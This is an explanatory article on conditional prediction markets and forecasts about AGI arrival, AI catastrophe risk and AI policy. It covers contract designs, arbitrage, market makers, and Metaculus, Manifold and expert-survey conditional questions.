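# Conditional prediction markets on AGI, catastrophe and AI policy

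## What a conditional prediction market is, and why people want one on AGI

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payment depends on a future event, such as an election result or a cut in interest rates. A conditional prediction market prices one event on the supposition that another happens. For example, traders might price the chance of a disaster if AI reaches human level by 2030, or the amount of damage AI will do if Congress passes a certain law. People who plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, would like both estimates, which an ordinary prediction market doesn't provide.

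### The ordinary contract

The simplest contract on AGI pays $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2030 and nothing otherwise. Each contract has written rules for what counts as AGI, and these differ between contracts.

Suppose the contract trades at 32 cents. It pays $1 if AGI happens and $0 otherwise, so someone who gives AGI a probability p values it at p dollars on average and expects a profit of p − c from buying at price c. Anyone who puts AGI above 32% therefore expects to profit by buying, while anyone who puts it below 32% expects to profit by selling, which is equivalent to buying the opposite "No" contract at 68 cents. The price separates buyers from sellers by the probability they give AGI, which is the basic reason for reading 32 cents as a 32% chance.

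People trade because they disagree about how likely an event is. If Mira thinks AGI by 2030 is 80% likely and Tom thinks it is 8% likely, Mira buys and Tom sells. Each purchase uses up the cheapest offer and leaves more expensive ones, so the price rises until Mira has as much money at risk as she wants.

The price at which they stop trading depends on how much money each of them has. Under the Kelly rule, a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money, a trader with wealth w and belief p buys w(p − c) / (c(1 − c)) contracts at price c, where a negative number means a sale. Setting total purchases equal to total sales and solving for c gives the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If Mira has $300 and Tom has $600, the price is (300 × 0.80 + 600 × 0.08) / 900, or 32 cents. A market price may therefore be a probability that no trader believes,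 as 32% is here.

The case for trusting the blend is that traders have money at stake. Someone with fresh news has a reason to trade on it at once, which moves the price before the news is public. Traders who are repeatedly wrong lose money to those who are right. Professionals also look for other people's errors. Eric Zitzewitz, a Dartmouth College economist who studies these markets, said that some institutions trade against the habits of small bettors, such as paying too much for long shots (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*).

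An early 2026 instalment of *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander's column on prediction markets, gives an example of how people use market prices. During protests in Iran, several thousand traders had put about $6 million into a contract on whether the country's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month, and its price was 20%. Alexander found the protests hard to gauge from the news and thought the price helped. Fees, interest and caution about risk move a price somewhat away from traders' average belief, but with that much money in the market, it is reasonable to treat the price as an estimate of the probability.

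### Adding a condition

A conditional contract adds an "if" to the question. For example, if AGI exists by the end of 2030, will an AI-caused disaster kill at least a million people before 2036? The arrival of AGI by the end of 2030 is the condition, and the disaster is the outcome.

The usual design is a called-off contract. A trader who pays 10 cents for one receives $1 if AGI arrives and the disaster follows, and nothing if AGI arrives and the disaster doesn't follow. If AGI doesn't arrive by the deadline, the contract is void and the trader gets the 10 cents back. Because neither side gains or loses money in that case, traders only need to estimate how likely the disaster is if AGI does arrive. A price of 10 cents then means roughly a 10% chance of disaster given AGI.

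The condition can also be somebody's choice. *Mantic Monday* describes two markets on whether the economy will be good four years after an election, one that counts if the Democrat wins and one that counts if the Republican does. A similar conditional pair on AI policy would forecast the damage from AI if the president signs an AI safety law and if the president does not. A gap between the two forecasts could reflect the law's effect, but it could also come from something that influences both whether the law is signed and how much damage occurs.

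### Why one price for catastrophe is not enough

Suppose that the only contract on offer is unconditional: $1 if an AI-caused disaster kills a million people before 2036. It trades at 4 cents. That looks like mildly good news, but the number is a product of two others. Leaving aside disasters that happen without AGI,

chance of disaster = chance of AGI × chance of disaster given AGI.

A low price may mean that AGI is unlikely to come soon, or that it is likely to come soon and fairly safe. Tom and Mira, who already disagree widely about the date, can each hold a different one of these views and still agree on the price.

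| | AGI by 2030 | Disaster, given AGI | Total risk | Total risk once AGI has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 8% | 50% | 4% | 50% |
| Mira | 80% | 5% | 4% | 5% |

At 4 cents, neither Tom nor Mira has any reason to trade the disaster contract with the other, so a reader of that market wouldn't see that they disagree. Their disagreement would show in the conditional contract, which Tom would happily buy from Mira at any price between 5 and 50 cents.

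The last column should worry a government most. If a laboratory builds AGI in 2029, Tom's estimate of the danger jumps to 50% overnight, while Mira's barely changes. A government that saw only the unconditional price of 4 cents the day before could not tell which estimate to prepare for.

The two views also call for different policies. A pause on AI development that halved the chance of AGI by 2030, without changing the danger of any AGI that did arrive, would cut the risk of disaster by 2 percentage points under either forecast. Under Tom's, the chance of AGI would fall by 4 points, half of which would have gone badly, so the pause would prevent one safe AGI for every disaster avoided. Under Mira's, it would fall by 40 points, 38 of which would have gone well, so the pause would prevent nineteen. Someone with Tom's beliefs has little reason to hurry but good reason to keep a plan for stopping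 ready. Someone with Mira's would rather spend on tests and safeguards that reduce the 5% chance that AGI goes badly, and on preparing workers and institutions for a change that is probably coming.

Real forecasters differ on both quantities too. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, polled attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Their median estimate of the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. The middle half of those answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045.

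People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). A respondent's date accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the risk figures, so a single total cannot represent both answers.

The organisers did not ask for the risk given AGI. Respondents' estimates of the risk by 2100 are probably not far from it, because most of them expect AGI long before then, though those estimates also cover nuclear war and all other causes. This approximation doesn't work for a contract that ends in 2035, because respondents are divided over whether AGI will have arrived by then. Markets might realistically settle on dates like 2035, and governments plan for them.

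Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. Those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards putting in fewer.

Most of the attendees had already chosen to make a career of working on such risks, so their estimates sit towards the worried end of opinion. Estimates from a wider group vary far more. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an earlier exercise with subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), the 5th and 95th percentile estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 were about one in a million and 37%, even after excluding seven people who answered zero.

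Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. The summit's organisers defined it as a system able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including manual work. One respondent said their dates would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. A conditional contract has the same problem, because changing the test for AGI changes which possible futures the price applies to.

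### Exchanges, play money and scored forecasts

The best-known sites use quite different methods to produce a probability such as "30%".

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges. Everything-PR's *Polymarket vs Kalshi* (2026) describes how both came to be regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Kalshi was approved as an exchange in November 2020. Polymarket began as a cryptocurrency platform, agreed in 2022 to a $1.4 million penalty for running an unregistered market, and made a deal in 2025 to buy an already licensed exchange.

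In October 2026 traders across the sector exchanged contracts with a face value of $123.6 billion, for which they paid $22.7 billion, according to figures from a16z crypto, part of a venture firm that has invested in Kalshi, in Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). Everything-PR puts Kalshi's volume that month at about $98 billion and that of Polymarket's US exchange at about $15 billion. (Face value counts every contract at the dollar it might pay, even if the buyer paid five cents.)

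Most of that money isn't bet on questions of public importance. Chernikova reports that sports contracts and combination bets made up about 85% of Kalshi's volume in the 30 days before November 20, and that finance and economics together made up less than 1%.

Manifold's users bet mana, a play-money currency that they cannot freely cash out, and anyone can write a question and open a market on it. Buying and selling set the price, much as on an exchange, but traders are rewarded mostly with reputation and the fun of being right. This makes it easy to ask odd questions or questions about the distant future. It also means that nobody can make a lot of money by correcting a badly wrong price.

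Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters enter probabilities, the site combines them into a community forecast, and it scores each forecaster once the answer is known. The scores are based on a logarithmic rule, under which a forecaster who gave probability q gets ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. For someone whose real belief is p, the average score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. Forecasters therefore do best on average by reporting what they believe. They don't need someone to bet against, and their wealth doesn't affect how much their forecasts count. A conditional question on Metaculus is strictly a conditional forecast rather than a market, but people use the two for the same purpose and often quote them side by side.

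### From decision markets to questions about AI

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea to his 1999 article "Decision Markets", which explained how market estimates that depend on a decision could advise the people making it. For instance, a firm choosing between two towns for a new shop could let its staff bet on the shop's revenue in each town, then cancel all bets on the town it rejected. Hanson soon called the use of such markets in government "futarchy", in which market prices would determine which policies to adopt to meet the goals voters set.

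Conditional prediction markets suit AI well, though it was not their original subject. The decisions are large, experts disagree, and much of the disagreement is conditional. Alexander, in *Mantic Monday*, calls conditional markets the strongest case for thinking that prediction markets could be revolutionary. The same column lists forecasting questions on which important disagreements depend, including whether scaling up current methods will lead to AGI, whether AI will be misaligned, and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. Alexander suggests that Polymarket and Kalshi may not have the right questions. Some of the listed questions will take a long time to resolve, some are conditional, and some are hard to settle, while sports bets bring in money now.

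The long wait is probably not the only obstacle. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 people had traded $3.1 billion on the 2028 elections on the two exchanges, more than on that month's midterms. But unlike those elections, AGI has no known date and no clear test for whether it has happened. American regulators also disapprove of contracts that might seem insensitive, such as bets on wars, so a contract on mass death from AI would be hard to justify to them.

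Most conditional questions about AGI are on Manifold and Metaculus, because posting a question there requires neither a regulator's approval nor a wealthy trader to take the other side.

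## How a contract's payments give a conditional probability

Suppose an exchange lists two contracts. One pays $1 if AGI exists by the end of 2030, and it trades at 40 cents. The other is a joint contract, which pays $1 only if AGI exists by then and an AI-caused catastrophe kills at least a million people before 2036. It trades at 4 cents. These prices imply a 40% chance of AGI and a 4% chance of both AGI and the catastrophe, so the implied chance of catastrophe given AGI is 4/40, or 10%.

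A called-off contract or a conditional question on Metaculus can produce the same 10%. The designs differ in when people get their money back and in how much a small mistake distorts the answer.

### The called-off contract

Let a be the chance that a trader gives to AGI by 2030, r the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives, and c the price of the called-off contract. With probability a × r both events happen and the buyer gains 1 − c. With probability a × (1 − r) AGI arrives without a catastrophe and the buyer loses c. Otherwise the buyer gets c back. The average profit is

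a × r × (1 − c) − a × (1 − r) × c = a × (r − c).

This is positive whenever r is above c, whatever the value of a. At a price of 10 cents, Tom, who thinks AGI has a probability of 8% and catastrophe given AGI 50%, buys and expects to make 3.2 cents per contract. Mira, who puts these probabilities at 80% and 5%, sells and expects to make 4 cents. Their probabilities for AGI differ tenfold, but whether they buy or sell at that price depends only on their views on r, so it is reasonable to read the price as an estimate of r.

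Because of the refund, traders can't withdraw their profits as soon as they sell. Bolton Bailey's *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) gives the example of a trader who buys 100 contracts at 10 cents each and sells them at 20 cents, making $10. If AGI doesn't arrive by the deadline, the exchange has to undo both trades, but the trader may already have withdrawn the $10. The exchange therefore has to hold the profit until it knows whether the condition has been met, which for AGI by 2030 could take another four years.

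### Joint contracts and four linked shares

A joint contract needs no refund. The conditional probability comes from dividing one price by another:

P(outcome | condition) = P(both) / P(condition).

Bailey proposes a single market with four types of share, one for each way that the condition and the outcome can turn out. With AGI as the condition, the prices might be:

| | Catastrophe before 2036 | No catastrophe | Total |
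|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2030 | 4¢ | 36¢ | 40¢ |
| No AGI by 2030 | 3¢ | 57¢ | 60¢ |
| Total | 7¢ | 93¢ | $1 |

Exactly one of the four shares will pay $1, so the exchange can always sell a complete set for $1 or buy it back at that price. The top row gives 4/40, or 10%, for catastrophe given AGI by 2030. The bottom row gives 3/60, or 5%, for catastrophe without it. (That 5% covers disasters caused by weaker AI and by AGI that arrives between 2031 and 2035.)

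In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) use shares of this kind for choices between actions. They point out that a trader's initial payment covers the most the trader can lose, so the exchange never has to collect more money later.

A trader who wants a refund can build one from these shares. One joint share costs 4 cents. A tenth of a "no AGI" share, meaning a tenth of each share in the bottom row, costs 6 cents. Together they cost 10 cents and pay the same as a called-off contract bought at 10 cents.

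| | Called-off contract | Joint share | 0.10 of a "no AGI" share | The two shares together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 10¢ | 4¢ | 6¢ | 10¢ |
| AGI and catastrophe | $1 | $1 | 0 | $1 |
| AGI, no catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No AGI by 2030 | 10¢ | 0 | 10¢ | 10¢ |

Arbitrage links the prices of these designs. If the called-off contract traded at 13 cents, a trader could sell one and spend 4 cents on a joint share and 7.8 cents on 0.13 of a "no AGI" share. The shares would cover whatever the trader owed in every case, leaving a guaranteed profit of 1.2 cents. If the contract traded at 7 cents, the reverse trades would make the same profit. Such trades push the called-off price towards the joint price divided by the AGI price, although fees and interest allow some difference between the two.

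The shares also let a trader withdraw a profit before it is known whether AGI will arrive. To copy 100 called-off contracts, a trader buys 100 joint shares and 10 "no AGI" shares for $10. Suppose the probability of catastrophe given AGI then rises to 20%, while the price of an "AGI" share stays at 40 cents. The joint shares are now worth $8 and the "no AGI" shares are still worth $6, so the trader can sell everything for $14 and withdraw a $4 profit. A holder of the called-off contracts has a $10 profit that counts only if AGI arrives. At a 40% chance of AGI, that profit is also worth $4, but the holder can't withdraw it yet.

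Bailey is less sure about the prices when a condition looks unlikely, because traders may put little money into shares that depend on it. One possible remedy is to run separate automated dealers for the conditional bets and let arbitrage connect them to the main market.

### How dividing magnifies an error

A joint price that is one cent too low, at 3 cents, gives a conditional probability of 7.5%, and one that is a cent too high gives 12.5%. Any error in the joint price is divided by the chance of the condition, so it matters more when the condition is unlikely. If AGI trades at 5 cents and the joint contract at half a cent, the conditional probability is still 10%, but a joint price one cent too high gives 1.5/5, or 30%.

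Some contracts can't trade at half a cent. Kalshi's *POLITICALOUTCOMESINSET* terms, which cover sets of political and economic results such as elections and the passage of bills, set the smallest price step at one cent. If a contract on AGI traded at 5 cents, each one-cent step in the joint contract's price would move the conditional probability by 20 percentage points.

With a called-off contract, traders quote the conditional probability directly, so a one-cent error in the price is only a one-point error in the probability. But traders have little incentive to correct even a large error. If AGI has a 5% chance and the called-off contract trades at 30 cents when it should trade at 10, a seller makes 0.05 × 20 cents on average, or one cent per contract. Correcting a 20-point error in the conditional probability earns the same one cent in either design.

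### The conditional pair on Metaculus

Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs, each built from two existing yes-or-no questions, a "parent" that supplies the condition and a "child" that supplies the outcome. Forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one if the parent resolves yes and one if it resolves no. Metaculus scores only the probability whose condition was met.

For example, a forecaster might enter 10% for catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2030 and 5% if it doesn't. Under the plain logarithmic rule, if AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows, the score is ln 0.10, or −2.30, and the 5% doesn't count. If AGI doesn't arrive and there is no catastrophe, the score is ln 0.95, or −0.05, and the 10% doesn't count. A false answer in one branch can't improve the score in the other, so an honest answer still gives the best expected score in both. But an unlikely condition weakens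 the incentive here too. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2030, a forecaster who thinks hard about the AGI branch has a 95% chance of getting no score for it.

One of the first pairs asked whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion. The parent question was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach 5% of the search market by March 2024. The community forecast was 56% if Bing reached that share and 44% if it did not. Metaculus noted that two people could agree on the chance of each event separately and still have quite different ideas of how the two were related, and they have to state those ideas when they forecast a pair.

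The site later allowed the answer to the child question to be a number or a date, but the answer to the parent must still be yes or no. To find out how the risk depends on the year AGI arrives, someone would have to set up several pairs with different deadlines.

People often use a pair to find the gap between its two forecasts, here 5 points. Betting on that gap alone is awkward, because a trader may be sure that AGI adds more than 5 points to the risk without knowing whether either price is too high or too low. In the discussion under the post on linked shares, Bailey suggests a partial solution for traders who trust the market's price for AGI. They can bet on both branches, with stakes in inverse proportion to the branches' probabilities. If AGI is priced at 40%, a trader would buy three called-off contracts on catastrophe given AGI for every two sold on catastrophe without it. The trader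 then profits on average if the true gap is larger than 5 points, whatever the two separate risks are. If the 40% is wrong, though, the average profit also depends partly on those separate risks.

### Checking that the numbers agree

The two conditional probabilities and the chance of AGI together fix the overall chance of catastrophe. This is the law of total probability:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe | no AGI)

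= 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 5% = 7%.

Suppose a separate contract on catastrophe before 2036, with or without AGI, trades at 3 cents. That price is too low, because the joint contract alone costs 4 cents and pays in fewer cases. A trader could buy the separate contract for 3 cents and sell the two catastrophe shares for 4 and 3 cents. The payments would cancel out whatever happened, and the trader would keep 4 cents. Nobody can make this trade on Metaculus, so a similar mismatch there may last until forecasters notice it.

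A quicker version of the test doesn't require knowing the chance of AGI. The overall probability is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it must lie between them. Forecasts of 10% with AGI and 5% without it are inconsistent with an overall forecast of 12%. In the Alphabet example, any overall forecast outside 44% to 56% would have been a mistake.

The test works only if the questions match exactly, including their deadlines and definitions of catastrophe. A failure shows that at least one number is wrong but not which one, and badly wrong numbers can still pass.

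Traders already use a simpler test of this kind when trading with real money. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, by Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, studies arbitrage on Polymarket, where exactly one of the possible answers to a question must turn out to be true. The answers' prices should therefore add up to $1, and traders can profit when they don't.

### Pricing many events in one system

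A combinatorial market keeps such prices consistent automatically by pricing many linked events in one system. The usual design relies on an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade, and on a formula of Hanson's called the logarithmic market scoring rule. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) explains, the program records how many shares people hold in each possible combination of events, and a trade costs the difference that it makes to a cost function. If q₁, q₂ and so on are the numbers of shares held, the cost function and the price of share i are

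C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …) and pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …).

The number b controls how much money it takes to move the prices. With b at 1,000 and the four prices above, a trader who buys about 234 "AGI and catastrophe" shares pays about $10.50 and raises their price from 4 to 5 cents. The other three prices fall in proportion. The price of AGI rises to 40.6 cents, the overall chance of catastrophe to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe given AGI to 12.3%. The chance of catastrophe without AGI stays at 5%. If the trader instead bought the called-off bundle, which neither gains nor loses money without AGI, the price of AGI would stay at exactly 40 cents and only the risk given AGI would change.

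Pricing becomes difficult with many events because each yes-or-no event doubles the number of combinations. Ten events have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. To price catastrophe given AGI and a safety law but no pause in development, the program has to add up the prices of every combination in which those things hold. The subsidy grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. If all combinations start at the same price, the most the program can lose is b times the logarithm of their number, or about $693 per event at this value of b.

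Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that calculating these prices exactly is #P-hard, even when the market severely limits what people can bet on. This means it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a large logical puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast general method. For some limited kinds of bet, a computer can quickly match traders with each other but can't quickly calculate the market maker's prices.

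One way round this is to assume that most events affect each other only through a few links. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) uses a Bayesian network to store the prices, a diagram that joins each event only to those it depends on directly. If thirty events form a chain, with each depending only on the one before, 59 probabilities are enough to describe all billion combinations. But only some bets fit the diagram. A bet that connects two distant events may create a link that the network doesn't have, and then the program must approximate. For AI, someone would have to decide in advance which links to include, and traders may disagree about, for instance, whether a chip export law affects the risk of catastrophe only by changing the date of AGI.

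### Using one stake for several conditions

Called-off contracts also tie up more money than they need to. Someone who bets $100 on catastrophe given AGI and $100 on catastrophe without AGI must deposit $200, even though one of the two bets will certainly be void.

*Logical share splitting*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a way to make both bets with $100. The trader first exchanges the $100 for 100 AGI shares and 100 "no AGI" shares, which together are always worth $100. The trader then exchanges the AGI shares, worth 40 cents each, for 1,000 joint shares at 4 cents, and the "no AGI" shares, worth 60 cents each, for 2,000 shares in a catastrophe without AGI at 3 cents. Buying the same positions through called-off bets would take two separate bets of $100 each. One AGI share buys ten joint shares, and this exchange rate gives a 10% probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives.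 A trader who keeps the "no AGI" shares instead of exchanging them gets $100 back if AGI doesn't arrive, as with the called-off contract.

The saving grows with the number of exclusive conditions. If the five conditions were AGI in 2027, in 2028, in 2029, in 2030 and after 2030, the same $100 could back a bet on each, whereas ordinary called-off contracts would need $500.

The name comes from a more general rule. A trader may swap a share in A and a share in B for a share in "A and B" and a share in "A or B". Both pairs pay nothing if neither event happens, $1 if one does and $2 if both do, so the swap can't create or destroy value. Repeating it produces shares in any logical combination of events. One commenter objected that a market in all these related statements would face the same exponential growth as before. The reply was that the exchange could enforce the rules for swaps and let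 traders make their own deals. That avoids the calculation, but many combinations would have no definite price at any moment. The post's author had not built such a market and knew of nobody who had.

### Whether combination bets could price two AI events

Kalshi and Polymarket sell joint contracts, which they call combos and bookmakers call parlays. According to Polymarket's *Combinatorial Positions*, a combo's Yes side pays only if every part, or "leg", wins, and a leg can be either side of an existing market. Four combos could therefore reproduce the four linked shares. If AGI arrived while the catastrophe question was still open, the holder of a joint combo could convert it into an ordinary share in the catastrophe market. Kalshi's *Combos* page gives the payout as the product of the legs' values, which is the same rule when each leg settles at $1 or $0.

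Getting a price is harder because neither exchange has a program that always offers one. Instead, a user asks professional traders for a quote on a particular combination. According to Polymarket's *Combos* guide, the traders have 400 milliseconds to respond and the user has ten seconds to accept. The exchange therefore doesn't have to price millions of combinations, but Kalshi warns that a request may go unanswered.

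A quote also includes the professionals' profit. El Safy's *How big is Kalshi's combo parlay market really* cites an estimate that Kalshi's customers lose 14.7% of the money they put into combos, including fees. At that margin, a joint contract worth 4 cents would cost about 4.7 cents, and dividing that by the AGI price would give a conditional probability of 11.7% instead of 10%.

The exchanges also choose which markets can be legs. Kalshi usually adds events close to their start, which doesn't suit AGI. Polymarket's *Get combo markets* describes a catalogue of permitted legs and illustrates it with a football match. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket US Launches Parlay-Style Combos Ahead of Football Season* reports that Polymarket's US exchange launched combos in August 2026 for sports only.

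Kalshi has come closest to what a joint AI price would need. *Kalshi Self-Certifies To Offer Politics, Economics Parlays* (O'Boyle, 2025) reports that Kalshi filed to offer combinations that could include legislative votes, executive orders and regulatory actions, so an AI law could in principle be a leg. But customers have shown little interest in such subjects. El Safy found that 99.89% of the legs in a sample of 135,426 open Kalshi combos from May 2026 were sports, although one of the main product lines also allows politics, cryptocurrency and economics. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) reports that combos overall made up about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion in third-quarter volume.

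Traders could therefore use combos to price two AI events jointly if an exchange accepted both as legs and a professional trader were willing to quote a price. That trader would also need a view on how the events are related, because multiplying their separate prices assumes they are unrelated. Multiplying gives 0.40 × 7 cents, or 2.8 cents, for AGI and catastrophe together. Dividing that by the AGI price returns 7%, the overall chance of catastrophe, so the result doesn't show how AGI changes the risk.

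## Conditional questions asked so far about AGI, catastrophe and AI law

The published conditional forecasts about AI come from three sources. Metaculus users make scored forecasts, Manifold users trade with mana, and researchers ask small groups of experts and skilled forecasters what they would expect if some event happened. Most of the questions are about how dangerous AGI would be. A few are about laws, and most of those concern a single bill that was never enacted.

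### How risk depends on the date AGI arrives

In *Forecasting thread* (September 2022), the forecaster elifland noted that there had been many surveys on when AGI would arrive or how likely an AI catastrophe was, but none, as far as elifland knew, on how the risk depends on the arrival date. The post invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk write, to forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) if AGI arrived in each of five periods. In October the idea became a group of questions on Metaculus.

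| AGI arrives | Risk shown on Metaculus | elifland's risk | elifland's chance of AGI in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 50% | 65% | 1% |
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 60% | 8% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 55% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% | 50% | 25% |
| 2060 or later (Metaculus stops at 2099) | 15% | 45% | 38% |

The Metaculus figures appear under the heading "My Prediction", beside a blank column headed "Me". They are probably the community's forecast, shown to a visitor who hadn't entered one, but the site doesn't label them that way. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives answers to the same question ranging from 50% down to 9.3%. Only the 50% figure matches the table, so the later figures are less certain than the earlier ones.

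In both columns, the risk is lower the later AGI arrives. From the first period to the last, the Metaculus risk drops by more than two-thirds and elifland's by less than a third. Multiplying each of elifland's risks by the chance of AGI in that period and adding up the results gives an overall risk of about 50%. Using the Metaculus risks with the same chances of AGI gives about 22%. Someone who expects AGI sooner would get a higher total from either column, even with the same conditional risks.

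According to elifland, the decline occurs because extra years allow more technical work on AI alignment. They might also bring more warning shots, meaning smaller accidents that alert people to the danger. But elifland was less sure that delay would help governments and companies cooperate, because by then the leading developers might care less about safety. The figures alone can't separate the effect of extra time from other differences between worlds with early and late AGI.

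The first of the five conditions, AGI before 2025, was not met, so the 50% forecast that depended on it cannot be tested. In March 2026, forecasters still expected the first general AI system in August 2032, according to a copy of the Metaculus question feed kept by Longterm Wiki. The second period runs for another three years. Metaculus plans to settle the group in January 2125, when few if any of the people who answered in 2022 will be alive.

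### The "Five Years After AGI" questions

In July 2024, Metaculus opened a set of 33 questions titled *Five Years After AGI* (2024). The most direct is will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024). By October 2025, 142 people had answered it, and the community forecast was 2%. The forecast was 1.8% the following month.

Forecasters were widely split. In October 2024, when the question had 70 forecasters, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2%. At least half of the forecasts were therefore at or below 1%, and the rest must have averaged roughly 25% or more to produce that mean. The median alone, though accurate, leaves out the sizeable minority who thought extinction quite likely.

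The question may also close too early. It is scheduled to close on 1 January 2036, which allows five full years after AGI only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030. If AGI arrives in August 2032, as Metaculus users expected in March 2026, the five years will end in August 2037. The question would then have to stay open past its scheduled date or close without a full answer.

Other Metaculus forecasts are hard to reconcile with this 2% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. The essay on aggregated forecasts cites a community forecast of 0.3% for human extinction before 2100. If AGI were certain to arrive by 2095, the 2% forecast would imply at least a 2% chance of extinction by 2100. For that chance to be only 0.3%, AGI could have no more than a 15% chance of arriving by 2095, yet Metaculus users expect it decades earlier. The two extinction forecasts may come from different years, but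 only a large change in opinion would explain the gap.

The essay also compares the 0.3% with the arrival-date group and with a third set of Metaculus questions, which implied a 12% chance that the world's population would fall by more than 95% by 2100. Its author thinks the 12% may be consistent with the arrival-date group, but that the 0.3% definitely isn't. Some of that difference arises because existential catastrophe covers more than extinction, and could include a future in which humans survive but have no control over events.

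One problem is that forecasters have little reason to try hard. The essay repeats complaints from a commenter called Linch that nobody gains by doing well on these questions, that useful feedback is rare, and that some people have joked about forecasting low because they won't be scored if everyone is dead. The scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters expect to be alive when the scores are given. Linch also thought that one of their comments had moved a community estimate by about 10%.

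A few Metaculus questions are extreme cases of this problem. In one opened in 2022, users forecast when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. No forecasters would be left to score if that happened. The median answer was March 2046, from 66 forecasters. In October 2025 the median was February 2046, from 71 forecasters, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2033 to 2086.

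Most of the other "Five Years After AGI" questions suppose both that AGI has arrived and that it hasn't caused extinction. In March 2026, 94 forecasters put the chance of universal basic income five years after AGI at 35%. Another 41 forecasters put the biological human population at 8.79 billion. In November 2025, *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (2024) stood at 11% with 44 forecasters. These forecasts cover only futures in which humanity survives, so they don't give a general picture of life after AGI.

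In *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the post that announced the series, the organiser advised readers to look at forecasters' reasoning before accepting the community forecast on some long-term questions. Forecasters have less of a track record over such periods. The organiser would simply accept the community forecast on short-term questions about subjects such as geopolitics. They put their own probability of an AI catastrophe, or p(doom), at around 60%.

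### Manifold markets on extinction

Manifold users have opened many markets that assume AI has caused human extinction. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several, including "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" The leading answer at the time was a slow takeover of resources, and the second was an engineered pandemic. Another market is about whether an AI that wipes out humanity will settle the relevant markets correctly.

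A commenter on the post pointed out that traders in many of these markets can't benefit if their shares win, which makes the markets "mana-weighted polls". No position in the market on how AI will kill everyone can pay out, because nobody could collect if AI did kill everyone, and the condition fails if it doesn't. The percentages reflect which answers people chose and how much mana they bet on them, without the usual pressure to correct a bad price.

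An ordinary market on whether AI will cause extinction has a different fault, because only people who bet against extinction can ever collect. A trader who cares only about mana should therefore bet against it at any price above zero, however likely extinction is.

This makes the market "Doom if AGI by 2040?" hard to interpret. In April 2026 it stood at 45% in a list of questions related to Manifold's *What will be the median pdoom of AI*, more than twenty times the Metaculus forecast of extinction within five years of AGI. Some of the difference may come from a broader meaning of "doom" and the longer time allowed for it. But if doom means that no traders survive, traders seeking a profit would push the price towards zero, so a price of 45% must come from people using mana to state an opinion.

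Markets on experts' opinions can pay out because people will be alive to see the answers. The same list included a market, at 33%, on whether the alignment researcher Paul Christiano will announce a rise of more than 10% in their p(doom) given AGI before 2100. Traders in that market have the usual incentive to be accurate, but they are forecasting a person's stated view rather than the catastrophe itself.

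### Conditional trees

A forecast about 2100 gives no feedback for decades, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tried to find questions that settle sooner. If an event that could happen by 2030 would greatly change someone's estimate of the risk of extinction, watching for that event is a way to learn about that risk. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses such events as its conditions. The outcome in every question is that AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

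The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each person first estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would change that estimate a lot. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either on its own or given an earlier event. For example, an expert might start with "AI companies' revenue keeps doubling" and then ask what would matter most if it did. The events form a tree, with a new estimate of the extinction risk at the end of each branch.

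The team turned these ideas into 75 questions with exact rules for settling them. For each question, eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that the event would happen, and the extinction risk if it did and if it didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate the question's "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate of extinction risk.

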